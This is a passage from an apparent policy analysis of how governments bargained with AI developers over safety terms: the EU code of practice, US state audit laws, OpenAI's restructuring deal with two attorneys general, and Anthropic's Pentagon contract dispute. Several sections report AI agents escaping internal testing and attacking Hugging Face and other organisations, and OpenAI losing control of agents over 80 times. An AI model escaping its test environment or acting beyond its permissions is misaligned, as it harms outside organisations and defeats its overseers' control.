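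Politics is a more plausible explanation for Meta's refusal. Bertuzzi reported that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Kaplan's statement that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" concerned European policy in general and did not single out outside testing. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI dealt with the same administration and signed, so politics explains Meta's choice only if a public refusal was worth more to Meta than to them. Meta may have expected many more demands from Brussels and wanted to discourage them, like the developer in the last section that fights an audit that would burden it little to avoid looking weak.

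Safety costs could also have contributed to Meta's decision not to sign. Meta was then publishing the weights of its main models, which lets anyone download and run them. A developer that does this cannot easily recall a model or monitor how people use it, and the experts acknowledged in the second draft that such companies have different tools for managing risk. Some of the code's measures might therefore have cost Meta more than they cost OpenAI. However, Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, and it signed the whole code.

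The public evidence does not show whether politics, safety costs or the legal uncertainty that Kaplan complained of mattered most in Meta's refusal. It would help if Meta compared its own measures with the code's, because the comparison would show which safety measures the company had declined to take. If Meta already hires independent evaluators on terms similar to the code's, the high cost of testing is probably not why it refused.

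xAI's choice is easier to interpret because, like Company C, it accepted only one part of the menu, the safety chapter. It apparently preferred signing that chapter to the alternative, perhaps partly for its reputation. Its signature does not show that its models are safer than Meta's.

### The first requests for information

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own tests and order companies to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's approach was very cooperative before that date.

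Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), so 24 August is more likely.

The Commission sent the requests in two sets. The first covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission sent the second set to more than 30 companies because they had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance. It is unclear from the published accounts whether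 these companies had signed the code.

In October the Commission sent further questions to two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. That July, OpenAI had revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic had said that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. The AI Office found the companies' voluntary explanations insufficient, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*.

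*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it applies only to models on the market, not to those in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during tests but do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If a court rejected this reading, the Commission could not use the threat of a fine to get stricter terms for internal testing.

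In Lisbon in November, Virkkunen announced another round of questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had sent incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The models of hidden information in earlier sections assume that the developer knows the facts the government lacks. If it doesn't, no menu or threat can make it reveal them, and the Commission would have to require better monitoring first.

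*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices. It describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

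By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Proceedings could worsen relations with Washington.

Signing did not protect OpenAI or Anthropic from questions, but it is less clear whether the Commission treats signatories better than others in similar circumstances. Virkkunen had also mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind and Meta, yet the accounts of the autumn requests name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's absence from these accounts is weak evidence that refusing to sign had no consequences, because its incidents may have been less serious and it may have been among the unnamed recipients in August. Signatories were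 expected to receive smaller fines, but the Commission has not yet fined any provider of these models.

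## Audit requirements in American state laws, 2024–2026

Some American state legislators wanted to require an independent audit every year, without the European code's exception for developers that have searched for a qualified outside evaluator and found none. California's legislature passed a bill with this requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 California and New York enacted AI safety laws that required no audit. Illinois adopted an audit requirement in July 2026 with the support of OpenAI, which had opposed California's 2024 bill.

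### California's first bill

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to write a safety plan before training began and to be able to shut the model down completely. It also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparably grave harm.

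From 2026, the developer would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would follow rules written by a state agency, read unredacted documents, and report on whether the developer had met all these duties. The developer would publish a redacted report, and the attorney general could ask for the full one. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed starting the audits in 2028, but legislators later moved the start to 2026.

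In a letter of 23 July that did not mention audits, Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if legislators accepted all the changes it requested. If they accepted only some, Anthropic said it "may or may not" support the result. It wanted the state not to judge the content of safety plans before any harm had occurred, and to drop a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division. It also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, and for about a dozen other changes.

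Anthropic said it had applied its own safety policy to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable for any company that could afford to train such a model. Outsiders could read the policy but could not see how much staff time it took. Anthropic had also already paid to develop a safety plan and would gain if its rivals had to write one too. Its claim was therefore better evidence of its own costs than of other companies' costs.

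In August legislators dropped the Frontier Model Division but kept a board that would regulate audits, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*. Wiener told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. The final text also made the quality of a developer's safety plan relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care, as Anthropic had asked. It kept the 72-hour deadline and the requirement that cloud companies check their customers' identities, though Anthropic had wanted to change both.

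In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and said companies like itself could feasibly comply. This time it did discuss the audit, and worried that the state could issue binding rules for auditors, who would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". If the state wrote those rules badly, audits might miss the main safety questions.

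In its July list, Anthropic evidently asked for more than it needed, since in August it thought the remaining burdens were likely to be manageable. It also kept its walk-away point private by not saying which changes would be enough. Negotiations often open this way, although Anthropic may simply have become less worried once it saw the new text.

### Would companies have left?

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter dated the same day as Anthropic's second letter. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, and warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. It also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. OpenAI did not estimate the cost of compliance or mention the audit. If its stated objection was its real one,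 easier audit terms would not have led it to support the bill.

Legislators could check part of this warning against the bill, which defined a developer by the model it trained, not by where it had its offices. Wiener replied that leaving California would not help a company that still did business there, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. To avoid the bill's requirements, a company would also have to give up its customers in the state.

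Some companies might have done that. Lofgren's letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, cites a news report that Meta would not release one of its models in the European Union. Wiener told LAist that similar predictions made in 2018 about California's privacy and net neutrality laws had not come true. But those laws imposed different costs on different companies.

The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September, so nobody found out. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He accepted that California might have to act alone and did not mention audits. He did not repeat the warnings about relocation, but they may have influenced him, since he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's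 50 leading AI companies.

Wiener had bargained with a company whose consent he did not need. The bill did need Governor Newsom's approval, but Newsom revealed little in public about his position. His spokesperson had told the Los Angeles Times only that he would judge the bill on its merits if it reached him. At that point he could sign or veto the bill but not rewrite it, so the legislature had in effect made a single offer without knowing which terms he would reject.

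### A second bill without the audit

Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended third-party audits in their final report. They wrote that "transparency and independent risk assessment are essential" to align commercial incentives with public welfare, as quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of the group's advice, but its final version did not require audits.

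SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic had requested a year earlier. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

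SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047 and reserves its strictest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for focusing on large models, yet he signed SB 53, which also focuses on them. He may have minded the threshold less because the duties attached to it were lighter, or it may never have been his main objection. Either way, Wiener could not have learned from the veto message alone that Newsom would sign a bill with a similar threshold.

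### New York's changes after passage

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had more room to bargain. The state legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, but the bill did not reach her until 9 December, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. She signed it ten days later after negotiating changes, which the legislature enacted in 2026.

The audit had already gone. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, provided for audit reports and employee protections. MultiState reports that neither the audits nor the whistleblower protections survived. (WTOP News, an American broadcaster, described New York's law as requiring a single audit, but the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) found nothing like the Illinois audit in either New York or California law.)

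The June version of New York's RAISE Act covered any company that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train its most advanced models (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). It also banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements*, 2025).

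The changes to New York's RAISE Act replaced the spending test with California's revenue test of $500 million. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The revised act follows California's law, which has no ban on release. As in the June version, developers have 72 hours to report an incident.

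Hochul could get these terms because a veto would have left the sponsors with no law. But the 90% cut in fines does not show that she got everything she could have, since the sponsors may also have wanted to match California. Shared rules spare developers a second compliance programme and make it harder for them to complain about a patchwork of state laws.

Hochul signed the June version before the legislature passed the changes it had agreed to. This created a commitment problem, because the legislature could have left the signed text in force. The New York State Senate's amending bill shows that the legislature kept its side of the bargain by repealing and replacing that text. Legislators had a practical reason to do so, because they would need the governor's signature on other bills.

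### Illinois brings the audit back

The Illinois Senate approved SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House approved it by 110 to 0, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The table compares SB 315 with the earlier bill and the final versions of the two laws.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
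|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, but only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The maximum fine in Illinois is $1 million.

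The audit required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is also narrower than the one proposed in California. The California auditor would have checked whether the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent grave harm. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework covering required topics, followed it, and met related disclosure duties. The developer decides most of what the framework contains.

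Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, explained the weakness of the bill's audit requirement in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). If a company promised to take four steps and took all four, the auditor would confirm it, even if the model was still dangerous. A developer that expected a strict auditor could also promise less. The law discourages this a little by requiring companies to publish their frameworks and justify any material change.

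The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on the result. It must be given access to the unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. To protect trade secrets, the developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Unlike California's attorney general under SB 1047, Illinois officials have no express right to see the full report.

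The fines may not be enough to make a reluctant developer hire an auditor. Suppose an audit cost $3 million a year and the state treated each missed audit as one violation. A developer would be fined $1 million for skipping the first audit and $3 million for each later one, so it would save $2 million in the first year and break even afterwards. But customers, investors and other regulators would notice a missing report and probably ask why. A developer could avoid scrutiny more safely by adopting a framework that is easy to meet than by unlawfully refusing an audit.

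### Objections that legislators could check

TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed the Illinois audit. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee in May 2026 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. Developers had made a similar complaint in Europe, saying that few assessors were ready.

Legislators could investigate whether capable audit firms existed more easily than they could test a forecast that engineers would leave. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said a working group of lawmakers had researched the question. He concluded that both small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. Legislators responded to concerns from Anthropic, Secure AI and others by amending the bill to clarify who could be an auditor and what the audit should cover. They also moved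 the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

Didech's research addressed only part of TechNet's objection. An accounting firm can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but two competent auditors might still disagree about whether the company had "substantially complied". The law refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which auditors have had little time to develop for AI safety, though the later start gives them time to agree on some.

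In 2024 Anthropic argued that SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would be more likely to distract people dealing with an incident than to help. Two years later it supported an Illinois bill with the same deadline. The two bills define incidents differently, so this support does not prove that Anthropic exaggerated in 2024. SB 1047 covered many events that merely increased the risk of grave harm, including unauthorised access to a model's weights. The Illinois bill counts a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so Anthropic would probably have far fewer reports to file under it.

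### Why OpenAI supported an audit in 2026

OpenAI had changed its position by the time Illinois voted. In April 2026 Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told a Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could help create a "de facto national direction of travel", though she still thought the federal government was better placed to lead. OpenAI later called SB 315 one of the country's strongest laws of its kind and, on the day the House passed the bill, released a governance framework designed to fit all three states' rules, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

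OpenAI's support for the Illinois law, which requires an audit, does not show that its opposition to the 2024 bill was a bluff. It had not claimed in 2024 that audits were too expensive, and the Illinois law was much milder, with no release ban, no shutdown duty and far smaller fines. Those differences could lead a company to oppose the first bill and support the second even if its costs had not changed.

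The Illinois audit may also have become cheaper for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both had signed the European code. The code's outside evaluations examine a model's risks, while the Illinois audit examines whether a company keeps its promises, so one cannot replace the other. Still, a company that has already arranged secure access for outsiders and organised its test records would spend less on the audit than a rival that had done neither. This could be another reason for a well-prepared company to support the law.

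Incidents probably made legislators more willing to insist on audits. At the signing, Didech mentioned a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. He also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents came to light after Illinois enacted the law, so it could not have influenced the vote. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* reports that the attack prompted the sponsors of the three state laws to ask developers for an independently verified agreement on the pace of development.

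Legislators had also become used to audit requirements in other laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares Illinois's audit requirement with those in the European Union's Digital Services Act and a South Carolina law on the design of online services for children. Familiarity would not have lowered the cost of an AI audit, but it may have made the idea seem less drastic than it did in 2024.

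The milder terms are the best documented of these explanations, because anyone can compare the bills. Better evidence about cost should be available in 2028. Each audit report must name the people who did the work and describe their methods and the information they reviewed. Unless companies redact too much of this, outsiders will be able to roughly estimate what an audit costs.

### Congress as an outside option

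Developers could also hope that Congress would override the states. SB 1047 expressly deferred to federal law where the two conflicted, and a federal statute could displace the later state laws too. This possibility affects how much a developer will give up for milder state terms.

Suppose a milder state law would save a developer $20 million. If the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that Congress will override state law before it takes effect, the expected saving is only $4 million, so the developer has little reason to compromise. If it puts the chance at 10%, the expected saving is $18 million. The state's negotiators do not know which estimate the developer holds, and the developer has a reason to sound confident that Congress will override the law.

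In 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that it did not expect federal legislation soon enough. Wiener told LAist that he would probably not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted, but that it was paralysed. When OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill in 2026, there was still no federal law of the kind it had asked for. It may have decided that three similar state laws were the best substitute available.

OpenAI could support Illinois's SB 315 without giving up its outside option, because it can comply with state law while asking Congress for a national standard. It may find that easier once several states agree on the details. The delay until 2028 also gives Congress more time to act before the first audit. OpenAI's support for SB 315 is therefore weak evidence that it had given up on federal legislation.

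### Rules for the auditors

A developer in Illinois chooses and pays its own auditor. The developer cannot make payment depend on a good result, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. An honest auditor may also lack the skill to notice what a company has left out.

California lawmakers have considered regulating auditors separately from requiring audits. A 2025 version of AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency, pay a fee and describe their protocols before doing any audit required by state statute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis also describes a mechanism for submitting reports to the agency, which would keep them for ten years after the auditor left the register and could share them with other agencies for enforcement. An auditor that valued its registration would have a reason not to approve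 a careless company.

SB 813 concerns the standards that auditors would apply. The version analysed in 2026 by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee includes an "advanced safety standard" for AI systems that go well beyond the minimum. If the state rewarded companies for meeting this standard, perhaps with lighter supervision, the minimum and advanced standards would work like the earlier menu of audits. Companies that could improve safety cheaply would be drawn to the advanced standard.

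A later New York State Senate bill would add outside verifiers to the RAISE Act and have a state office update the rules as the market for verifiers develops. California's AB 1405 leaves a gap because its rules apply only to audits required by state statute, and SB 53 requires none. If "state statute" means a California statute, an auditor could examine a California developer for Illinois without enrolling in California.

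## OpenAI's restructuring and two attorneys general, 2024–2025

Delaware and California obtained safety terms from OpenAI in October 2025 without passing a law. OpenAI wanted to change its corporate form, and because a charity controlled the company, either state's attorney general could have gone to court to block the change. Both agreed not to object, on conditions that included a committee with the power to halt the release of a model.

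### Why OpenAI needed two officials

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It later set up a for-profit business, which it controlled, to raise money from investors. In 2024 its executives wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that earns profits for shareholders but also has a stated public purpose.

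A charity's directors cannot simply give its assets to private investors, and the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit included its control of the business. A charity has no shareholders who could sue if its directors sold those assets too cheaply. State law instead gives the attorney general the job of protecting the assets. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable trusts and protects their assets. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's agreement with OpenAI, cites a statute that extends this power to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

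Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a "Statement of No Objection", which Fortune (2025) described as a critical regulatory hurdle. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, promised not to object if certain conditions held. Neither issued a licence. An objection would probably have led to a lawsuit, and investors might have refused to pay for shares that a court could later cancel.

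OpenAI could have disputed the extent of California's authority. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying fully with its legal obligations. In a footnote, it set aside its critics' arguments about the scope of his authority and about whether California or Delaware law applied. OpenAI could still have raised those points in court if the talks had failed.

### From the first plan to the settlement

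Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan came out. OpenAI published the plan in December. Under it, the nonprofit would have become a separate organisation doing charitable work, with no explicit role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by legal and AI policy groups. Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, and worked with Bonta's office.

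In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. They probably deserve much of the credit, but OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit from co-founder Elon Musk and a petition from critics who wanted Bonta to act.

The revised plan still left open how the nonprofit would use its control. In early September the two attorneys general met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, and then wrote to the company about their "serious concerns" over the safety of ChatGPT, especially for children and teenagers, according to the Associated Press' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). Parents had recently sued OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide, as The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned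 about OpenAI* reported. Both attorneys general were still reviewing the restructuring, so OpenAI had good reason to answer their complaint quickly. Later that month Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

OpenAI signed the agreement with California on 27 October, and Jennings announced her decision the next day. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025). It also holds a special class of shares that lets it alone appoint the company's directors.

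### The committee and the other safety terms

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The nonprofit and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety decisions, and must send Bonta a copy. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

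The committee already had these powers. The nonprofit's board had set out its authority in September 2024, and the California agreement records that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt a release. The officials won a great deal compared with OpenAI's first plan, but OpenAI gave up very little of what it had before the talks began. A company can make the existing arrangement look like a concession by first proposing to abolish it, though OpenAI may have proposed a full separation simply because its investors wanted one.

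Other terms in the California agreement concern directors, information and the company's location:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duties | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | The agreement does not define safety and security issues |
| Independence | Within a year, a second nonprofit director, besides Kolter, would stay off the company's board | All the other directors may sit on both boards |
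| Notice | The nonprofit must tell Bonta 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a cut in its special rights or a move out of California | Bonta has no express veto |
| Access | Senior managers will be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and nonprofit directors twice a year | The agreement calls for "timely information" without listing it |
| Headquarters | The nonprofit and the company will have their headquarters in California | The promise is subject to the mission and to directors' duties under Delaware law |

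The duty on directors is the most unusual of these terms. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against the public purpose. Under this term, a director who voted to release a dangerous model because a delay would hurt the share price would violate the company's charter. But a director who honestly believed an early release served humanity could still vote for it, and an outsider would find it hard to tell the two apart.

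Bonta announced in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that OpenAI "will remain right here in California". The agreement is weaker, because if the directors decided that the mission required a move, they would mainly have to give him three weeks' notice.

Neither side can end the agreement alone. Either can take a dispute over it to a San Francisco court, but the agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide what OpenAI should do or pay.

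### What each side kept hidden

OpenAI was under pressure to finish restructuring by the end of 2025. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had announced that it might cut a planned investment from as much as $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI missed that deadline. The condition was public, but the attorneys general could not know whether SoftBank would extend the deadline or other investors would replace the money. OpenAI's managers probably had a better idea, and they had a reason to appear less hurried than they were.

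In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of resistance to the restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. Both could be true, since executives often discuss options they do not expect to use.

If OpenAI had left California, Jennings would still have had authority over its Delaware nonprofit, and Bonta would have kept his for as long as the nonprofit did business or held assets in California. But the state could have lost jobs and tax revenue, and the agreement opens with several paragraphs about both. Bonta may have asked for the promise on headquarters because he thought a move was possible, or because it would please voters even if he thought OpenAI was bluffing.

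OpenAI could not be sure that either official would sue. A case against one of California's most valuable companies would have been expensive, and the state might have lost. Early in 2025, Bonta asked a federal judge to dismiss him from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He argued partly that the Eleventh Amendment, which limits lawsuits against states in federal court, protected him. The request could have looked like reluctance to fight the company, but an official preparing his own case in state court might have made the same argument.

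Jennings's hiring of outside lawyers and bankers was a slightly better sign of resolve, because it cost money. But she would have needed them anyway to work out whether the nonprofit was getting a fair share of the company. OpenAI settled before it could find out what either official would have done without a settlement.

### Leverage that ends with consent

Delay hurt OpenAI in the restructuring because OpenAI was the one seeking a change. When a state tries to pass a new safety rule, by contrast, a developer can usually carry on as before until the rule takes effect. For example, OpenAI did not have to change anything when California's governor vetoed SB 1047.

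Suppose finishing a restructuring on time is worth $10 billion more to a company than finishing late. The company thinks a lawsuit would make it miss the date, and that there is a 50% chance officials will sue if it refuses their safety terms. Its expected loss from refusing is $5 billion, so it should accept any terms that cost less than that. The officials only need a case that would last past the deadline, even if they would eventually lose it.

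If the company puts the chance of a lawsuit at only 10%, it will accept only terms that cost it $1 billion or less. An official's reputation for going to court can therefore matter more than the legal merits of the case. An investor willing to extend the deadline would also weaken the officials' bargaining position, perhaps without their knowing it.

Suppose the officials consent and the company completes the transaction. One of its promises costs $200 million a year to keep, and breaking it would bring an average penalty of $100 million a year. The company gains by breaking the promise, even though it would have paid far more to get the consent. This is the commitment problem Fearon described between states. Officials can reduce it by asking for changes that take effect when the transaction closes, such as OpenAI's charter clause and the nonprofit's special shares. Promises to supply information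 or staff are weaker, because the company has to keep them year after year.

Bonta consented on the condition that OpenAI had left out no important facts, and he reserved all his other rights. If he later found that the company had misled him, he could argue that his consent no longer held. But a court would hesitate to undo a restructuring after employees and investors had received their shares, and OpenAI's lawyers would know this. The state may have a better opportunity when OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. If the sale required a change to the nonprofit's special rights, the nonprofit would have to notify Bonta first.

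Governments also have this kind of leverage only over companies that need their consent. Google and Meta had no controlling charity for an attorney general to protect, so the settlement could not slow them down. If OpenAI's committee held back a model and a rival released a similar one a week later, the public would gain little from the delay.

### The critics and the record in 2026

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) considered the restructuring a major loss for the public but thought the duty on directors was crucial. It doubted that part-time directors could supervise the company and found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff.

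The officials replied that they would enforce the terms. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". These promises were not binding, and by then both officials had given up their strongest means of pressure.

The best evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no pushback. This counts against Weissman's view, but the dates of the two requests and the reasons for them are not public, so one or both may have come before the settlement. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee or that it asks only for delays they can easily accept.

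OpenAI also met the deadline for a second independent director when the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners, points out that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on the company's board.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during internal testing, so a power to halt releases would not have stopped them. The committee could have demanded safer tests, but only if someone had told it about the danger. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests by 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about this at the time. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

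Bonta opened his own investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On 16 November he sued the foundation and the company for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. He could bring both claims against a company with no charitable owner. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. He says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

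OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If Bonta's account is accurate, he now needs a court to get the kind of information that OpenAI had a strong reason to hand over in 2025, when it could have lost his consent by leaving out an important fact. But OpenAI's lawyers would probably have been more guarded in 2026 anyway, since anything they disclosed about the attack could help people who wanted to sue. Bonta has also shown that he is willing to take OpenAI to court, though he might not have been in 2025, before its agents had attacked anyone.

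## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026

The attorneys general wanted OpenAI to accept more safety controls, but in early 2026 the Pentagon, negotiating as a buyer rather than a regulator, asked Anthropic to remove two limits on how the armed forces could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security. The case is useful because the lawsuits that followed put emails and sworn accounts of the meetings on the public record, so outsiders know far more than usual about what each side offered.

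### Two limits in a working contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude would pick a target and launch a strike by itself. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives this history, mostly from undisputed facts.

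The two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. The department did not treat the limits as a danger at the time and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025, during talks about a new military platform, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days (Rinehart, *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, 2026).

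Anthropic set the limit on autonomous attacks because it thought Claude could not yet carry them out reliably. It defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI made possible new kinds of monitoring that existing law did not address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

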